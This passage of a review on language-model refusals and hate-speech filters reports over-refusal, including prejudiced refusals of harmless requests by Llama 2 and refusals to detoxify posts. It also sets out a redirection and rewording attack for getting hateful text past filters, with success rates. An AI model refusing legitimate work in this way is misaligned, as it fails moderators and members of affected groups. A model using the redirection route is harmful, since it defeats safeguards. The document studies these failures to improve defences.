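H is how hateful the comment is, D is how hard it is for any comment to score highly on the question, and T is the extra step needed to reach the higher answer. S is the rater's general threshold for seeing a comment as hateful, and B raises or lowers that threshold for a particular target group.

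Suppose a language model is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers for a typical comment, and B is 0.3 when the target is gay people. The odds of the more hateful answer then fall from 1 to about 0.74, and its probability falls from 50 to about 43 per cent. The comment is no less hateful, but the model's threshold for rating it as hateful is higher.

Sachdeva and Boudol took H and D from an existing collection of social media comments rated by more than 11,000 people. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated 5,990 of the comments, which targeted 14 groups. Of the 126 values of B, 82 differed significantly from zero, far more than chance would produce.

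All nine models had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, and most did for comments targeting Jews. Thresholds were generally higher for comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models tended to have higher thresholds and the less capable ones lower. Overall, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to which group was targeted.

The results for Muslims and Jews resemble the refusals in Khorramrouz and Levy's template swaps, where these were the best-protected religious groups. If a filter built on such a model has the same sensitivities, it will add the most protection where the first model's refusals are already strongest.

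These thresholds are relative to human ratings, which may also be uneven. If people tended to underrate hostility towards Muslims, a fair model would seem to have a low threshold for it. A high threshold for hostility towards gay people also doesn't mean that a model misses more of it than people do. In a separate comparison on 70 comments, all nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did.

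### Commercial moderation services

Companies also sell moderation services that developers can use to check a model's output. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested one of these services, OpenAI's moderation system, as it was in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates and changed the group in each sentence. The system flagged negative comments about women much more often than the same comments about men, and comments about liberals more often than those about conservatives. It gave little protection to elderly people or people with little education.

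The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the study, and Rozado emphasised the system's apparent political leaning. The method is a sound way to show unequal treatment, but many of the test comments were mild, and a fair filter might have allowed them for every group.

Rozado's result and Wang and Song's could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Rozado compared women with men, while Wang and Song compared them with six minorities or disadvantaged groups. Women could easily be better protected than men but less protected than trans people or Muslims. The systems are also more than three years apart.

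Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services with about five million queries. The services came from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes a tool called Perspective. All five often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. This habit leads to two opposite errors:

- The services missed implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs, and they missed it most when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.
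- They wrongly flagged replies that challenged hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others. The services blocked too much harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people and too little implicit hatred toward them.

These services' reliance on group names can help them catch redirected text, which usually names its new target. But Llama sometimes made a text milder when redirecting it, and the services tend to miss hatred in forms such as a polite essay built on stereotypes.

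### Detectors on machine-written text

Most hate speech detectors were trained on text written by people, but an output filter has to judge text written by a language model. Becker and colleagues tested nine detectors on such text in their replication of *HateBench*. OpenAI's newer moderation classifier had an F1 score of 94 per cent on GPT-3.5's text but only 66 per cent on GPT-4's. Part of the drop is expected because less of GPT-4's text was hateful, which makes false alarms weigh more heavily in the score.

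Eight of the nine detectors did badly on text about gay people, mainly because they flagged harmless sentences. One such sentence said that gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of these flags were wrong. The new dataset has only 486 replies per group, so these counts must include texts from elsewhere.

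Becker and colleagues trace the problem to how they chose each detector's cut-off, the score at which a text counts as hateful. They used the cut-off that gave each detector the best overall F1 score. The false alarms did not appear when they reran the test on the original study's results. A cut-off that is best on average can evidently be bad for a single group, and a developer who checks only the average won't notice.

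The performance of language models used as judges also varied by group. Measured against human labels, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 96 per cent for text about Christians, but only about 75 per cent for Asian people and 76 per cent for Black people. Differences in each group's mix of hateful and harmless text may explain some of this variation too.

Someone who expects a filter can also reword the text until it passes. Becker and colleagues tried five automatic ways of doing this, and even the least effective got 71 per cent of hateful texts past OpenAI's newer classifier, or 67 per cent on a fairer sample.

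### Do filters agree with one another and with people?

Guard models often disagree about what to block. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for training. They also ran four pretraining filters, which remove unwanted text before a model learns from it.

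Among the guard models, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The models flag different kinds of content. On sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and how groups are represented. A developer who switches guard models may therefore change which hateful texts get through.

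The guard models agreed more on which groups to flag. The table shows the percentage of sentences each one flagged, by the group mentioned.

| Group mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Cisgender (not transgender) people | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Women | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Men | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Central Americans | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

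Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems erase marginalised groups. The rates are less alarming than they look, because they cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. Sentences about different groups also differ in other ways. One of the pretraining filters, a list of sexual words, matched 99.3 per cent of the sentences about Central Americans. Many of those sentences may have been adult advertising, which a guard model could flag regardless of the nationality mentioned. Changing only the group named in each sentence would show whether the guard model is reacting to the group or to the rest of the text.

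Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that the guard models flagged and 88.5 per cent of those that the pretraining filters flagged. These aren't ordinary false alarm rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students decided whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should have written it. The students disagreed with each other on 15 per cent of their decisions.

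Pretraining filters can't stop redirected text, because they run before the model is trained. They could make selective refusal worse if they remove many harmless sentences about a group, since the training data would then contain fewer ordinary mentions of that group. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Adding exceptions to the rules

More detailed instructions can make a filter fairer. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) had one language model analyze the mistakes another, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made on a few hundred labelled posts and write roughly ten extra rules. Gemini then checked for exceptions, such as friendly use of slang, before it looked for violations.

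On HateXplain, a collection of posts, the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model wrongly labelled hate speech fell from 40.9 to 16.8 per cent. The model also got better at identifying real hate speech. But the false alarm rate fell unevenly, from 13.8 per cent to zero for posts about women and from 81.8 to 63.6 per cent for posts about Jews. The rates for posts about Jews are very rough because there were only 11 such posts, but the gap between the two groups hardly shrank.

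On a second collection, where the model's main problem was that it missed implied prejudice, the new rules caught more of it but also raised false alarms from 7.4 to 18.5 per cent, or from two to five of 27 posts. That increase could easily be chance, but rules written to catch subtle hatred could plausibly also catch more harmless text.

### When a filter would stop redirected text

Even an uneven filter can be good at stopping the indirect attack. The attack ends with text about a group that the model protects well, and if the filter is also sensitive to that group, it will catch most of the results. The user also has to get the first text past the filter. If F_g and F_h are the shares of hateful text about groups g and h that the filter blocks, and c_h and t are the chances that the model writes the first text and then redirects it, the indirect attack succeeds with probability:

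c_h × (1 − F_h) × t × (1 − F_g)

The table uses the earlier example, in which the model complies with 5 per cent of direct requests about g and 60 per cent of those about h, and redirects text 90 per cent of the time. It shows the chance of obtaining text by either route, using invented rates for the filter.

| Filter | Chance of text about g | Chance of text about h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 62% |
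| Blocks 90% for g, 50% for h | 3% | 30% |
| Blocks 70% for both | 6% | 18% |
| Blocks 20% for both | 37% | 49% |

In the second row, the filter has the same bias as the model. It blocks nearly all text about g, but a user who will accept text about h still succeeds almost a third of the time. An even filter with the same average rate protects h much better and g only slightly worse. A filter with the same bias as the model can therefore solve the redirection problem while leaving the less-protected group exposed.

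The last row is closer to what might happen with mild or implicit hatred. A filter that misses most of it leaves both routes open, even if it treats every group equally. The real figures could also be worse than the formula's results, because the formula treats the model's decisions and the filter's as independent. If a model writes a hateful text, a filter built on a similar model will probably pass it. A filter from a different developer may help, since Llama Guard and the other guard models often disagreed, but all three flagged the same groups more often.

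If the user supplies hostile text from a website, a filter that reads only the model's output has one chance to block it instead of two. With the rates in the second row, redirection would succeed 9 per cent of the time. A filter on the user's prompt would restore the second chance, but it would also block moderators and historians who supply hateful text for good reasons.

A filter also protects only the services that run it. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B, the model the indirect attack worked on, and use it without a filter.

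## What does broader refusal cost people with legitimate requests?

A developer could protect the less-protected groups by making a model refuse more requests about every group, but this would also turn away some of the many people who have good reasons to ask for help with text about hatred or identity. The evidence so far suggests that the extra refusals would affect some groups more than others and might not make the model much safer.

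### Moderators, researchers and campaigners

Content moderators have to judge how offensive a post is, and some models refuse to help. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to rate the offensiveness of short texts. The models refused 14.68 per cent of the requests on average, ranging from zero for Qwen 2.5 32B to 87.36 per cent for Llama 2 13B. Later Llama models refused far less often.

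Many of the refusals occurred because the prompts told the model to answer as a person with a stated identity. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18 per cent of these prompts but almost none of the prompts without an identity. Across this task and a similar one about politeness, models refused an average of 14.67 per cent of requests to answer as a Black person and 4.24 per cent of requests to answer as an able-bodied person. A researcher simulating how different readers react to a post would therefore lose more answers for some readers than for others.

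Refusals can also distort research. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers had language models edit posts written by people. The models refused to edit some posts that contained hate speech or other offensive content, and the researchers dropped those cases. The remaining posts are presumably milder than the full set, so the results are weaker evidence of how models edit hateful posts.

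Broader refusal can also disadvantage people writing about their own group. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a user who was proud of being Jewish. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found that language models often flagged reclaimed slurs as harmful.

A guardrail can weaken a model's answer to hatred without blocking it. In *Is Safer Better?* (2024), Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write replies to messages from a white supremacist forum. When the prompt included a general instruction to avoid harmful, prejudiced or negative content, the replies had fewer supporting arguments and weaker logic. Raters did not find the replies less safe when the instruction was left out. This was a small study of one early model.

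### Does refusing more make a model safer?

In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of open-weight models, models that refused more harmless prompts did not reliably comply with fewer harmful ones. One of their benchmarks, OR-Bench, has 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 655 that are harmful. Across 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was only −0.032, whereas a strong trade-off would have given a value near −1.

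The table compares four models on OR-Bench, which covers many kinds of harm, and on ToxiGen, where every prompt is about a demographic group.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
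| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 50.04% | 4.22% |

On OR-Bench, Llama and Qwen each complied with only one or two harmful prompts, but Llama refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen. DeepSeek hardly ever refused a harmless prompt but complied with nearly 30 per cent of the harmful ones. Airavata did badly on both measures.

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published rates is about −0.40, which would fit a modest trade-off but could still be chance with 20 models. On ToxiGen the correlation is positive, about 0.7 with Airavata and 0.4 without it, so the models that refused the most harmless prompts also tended to comply with more hateful ones. The most likely explanation is that some models are bad at distinguishing harmless prompts from hateful ones.

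Comparing different models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. If a model refuses any prompt that seems harmful enough, lowering that threshold makes it refuse more hateful requests and more harmless ones. Only distinguishing the two more accurately can reduce both missed hateful requests and mistaken refusals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in tests of cyber-related coding, but also refused more legitimate ones.

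Models can avoid this trade-off. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to a high share of harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Qwen 2.5's good results are a weaker sign of progress because the audit used undisguised prompts. The later Qwen3-32B did badly against Brito and colleagues' disguised attacks.

### Over-refused and still poorly protected

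Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61 per cent of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen. The rate was highest for prompts that mentioned Jewish people, at 16.32 per cent, followed by Latinos at 11.52 per cent. The model's harmful compliance was also above its average for both groups, so there is no sign that the additional refusals protected them better. However, the compliance figures are based on fewer than 20 harmful replies per group, so they don't prove that the model protected either group badly.

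A group can get the worst of both because refusing is only one way to handle a hateful prompt safely. A model can also reply and reject the prejudice. Take 100 harmless and 100 hateful prompts about each of two invented groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 16 | 5 |
| Hateful prompts refused | 60 | 50 |
| Hateful prompts answered safely | 30 | 49 |
| Hateful prompts answered with harmful content | 10 | 1 |

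The model refuses more prompts of both kinds about group A, but writes ten times as much harmful text about that group. This could happen if it refuses whenever A's name appears beside an emotional word. It would then refuse a member of the group who writes about pride or grief, but accept a calmly worded stereotype. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar combination in commercial moderation services.

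### What happened with Llama 2

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had already refused harmless requests more often for some demographic groups than for others. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) asked its chat models to complete harmless sentences, such as one about a person getting onto a plane. The researchers used the same templates for every group and indicated the group only through names associated with it. People labelled all of the roughly 21,500 replies.

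| Share of prompts refused | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim names | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| White American names | 2% | 4% | 26% |

These figures leave out what Chehbouni and colleagues call harmful refusals, in which the model's reason for declining is prejudiced. For example, the 70B model declined to name the activity Mohammed had signed his children up for, on the grounds that it could not suggest anything that might promote violence. When the parent was called John, it suggested an art class. With harmful refusals included, the 70B model declined half of the prompts with Muslim names and about a third of those with White names.

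The first Llama model, which had far fewer safeguards, refused none of the prompts but made a harmful association in 6 per cent of its replies. Such answers almost disappeared in Llama 2, but some of the prejudice now appeared in its refusals, all of which an automatic toxicity classifier scored as zero. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the result as a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a product works worse for some groups than for others.

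### Requests to remove the hatred from a text

Moderators and website owners sometimes want to keep what a post says but remove the abuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested nine models on this task, called detoxification. They told the models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English texts from three collections while preserving the meaning.

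Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 per cent for Qwen3 30B on one collection to 32.5 per cent for Mixtral on another. The refused texts were usually more toxic than average, so models were most likely to refuse the texts that most needed cleaning up. Swear words mattered less, and only about a fifth of the refused texts in the collection with the highest refusal rates contained any.

Im and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it added a moral lecture, even when it also cleaned up the text. A user can delete the lecture, so the refusal rates overstate how often people failed to get what they needed. The judge model gave the same label as one of the human annotators on 83.5 per cent of a sample, which makes the lowest refusal rates particularly uncertain.

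To find out which subjects drew the most refusals, Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = category's share of refused texts ÷ category's share of all texts

Suppose a collection has 10,000 texts, each in one category, and 1,000 of them are about nationality. A model refuses 1,000 texts, including 163 about nationality. Nationality makes up 16.3 per cent of the refusals but 10 per cent of the collection, so its bias ratio is 1.63. The model therefore refuses 16.3 per cent of the texts about nationality, compared with 10 per cent of all texts.

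| Category | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideologies | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratio doesn't show how often a model refuses. If the overall rate were 3 per cent, a ratio of 1.63 would mean refusing about 5 per cent of texts about nationality, a much smaller problem than refusing 16 per cent. The texts in each category also differ in more than their subject. If the texts about nationality were more toxic, even a model that ignored the subject would refuse more of them.

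Five of the models also processed texts in other languages. Refusal rates were highest in Spanish, at over 40 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, and lowest in Chinese. Im and colleagues think the low Chinese rates probably reflect a weaker ability to recognise toxic text, so a low refusal rate doesn't always mean good judgement.

### Telling a clean-up from a redirection

A ban on rewriting hateful text would stop the indirect attack, but it would also stop detoxification. Both requests supply a hateful text and ask for a new version, but they differ in what the new version should contain.

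| Request | Hostility in the result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hatred | Much lower | Same, or none |
| Translate for a moderator | Same | Same |
| Make the text more insulting | Higher | Same |
| Redirect at another group | Usually about the same | New |

A guardrail could therefore compare the output with the original and check whether it adds a hateful claim about any group. Cleaning up or translating a text would pass this test, but redirecting it at another group would fail, even if Llama's tendency to soften text made the new version slightly milder.

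The comparison wouldn't settle every case. Removing slurs while preserving the meaning can make hateful text polite, and filters are more likely to miss it. Im and colleagues treat every refusal to detoxify as a mistake, but there is some reason to refuse when the meaning to be preserved is itself prejudiced. The model could instead remove the abuse and say that the underlying claim is still hateful.

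Researchers who study selective refusal also sometimes need the edit that the test would forbid. Khorramrouz and Levy had to ask Llama for it to test redirection. Researchers can fill in templates for identity swaps without a language model, so a ban would hinder them less than it would hinder a moderator with thousands of posts to clean up.

Teachers need a different exception, because they may need the model to supply an example of hatred. OpenAI's October 2025 rules allow hateful content in a critical, analytical or educational context, provided the reply doesn't endorse it. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for propaganda that dehumanises an ethnic group and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should quote a line from a 1930s leaflet, label it as propaganda and explain the harm. Quoting the line without that criticism would break the rules.

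### What a test of a defence should include

A fair test has to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and report each by group, because averages can hide which groups a defence helps and which it harms. The figures below are for a hypothetical defence tested on equal numbers of prompts about two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 10% → 2% | 30% → 18% | 20% → 10% |
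| Over-refusal | 6% → 14% | 4% → 2% | 5% → 8% |

On average, the defence halves harmful compliance and adds 3 points of over-refusal. All of the added over-refusal affects people asking harmless questions about group A, and the model still writes harmful text about group B in nearly a fifth of cases.

The harmful prompts should include plain requests, disguised ones and requests to change which group a text targets. The harmless prompts should name the same groups and cover realistic requests, such as cleaning up a post, replying to an insult or describing one's own religion. If a request makes sense for every group, only the group's name should change from one version to the next.

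Partial refusals need their own category because they can count against a model either for complying with a harmful request or for hindering a legitimate one. A hateful joke is still harmful with a disclaimer, and a user who gets a cleaned-up post with a lecture attached still gets most of the help. Al Hasan and Biswas also recommend using several judge models, which matters most when judging harmful compliance.

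To detect a rise in over-refusal from 5 to 8 per cent for a single group, such a test needs roughly 1,000 harmless prompts about that group before the defence is applied and as many after it. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless prompts spread across 20 groups could detect that rise in the overall average but would usually miss it in any one group.
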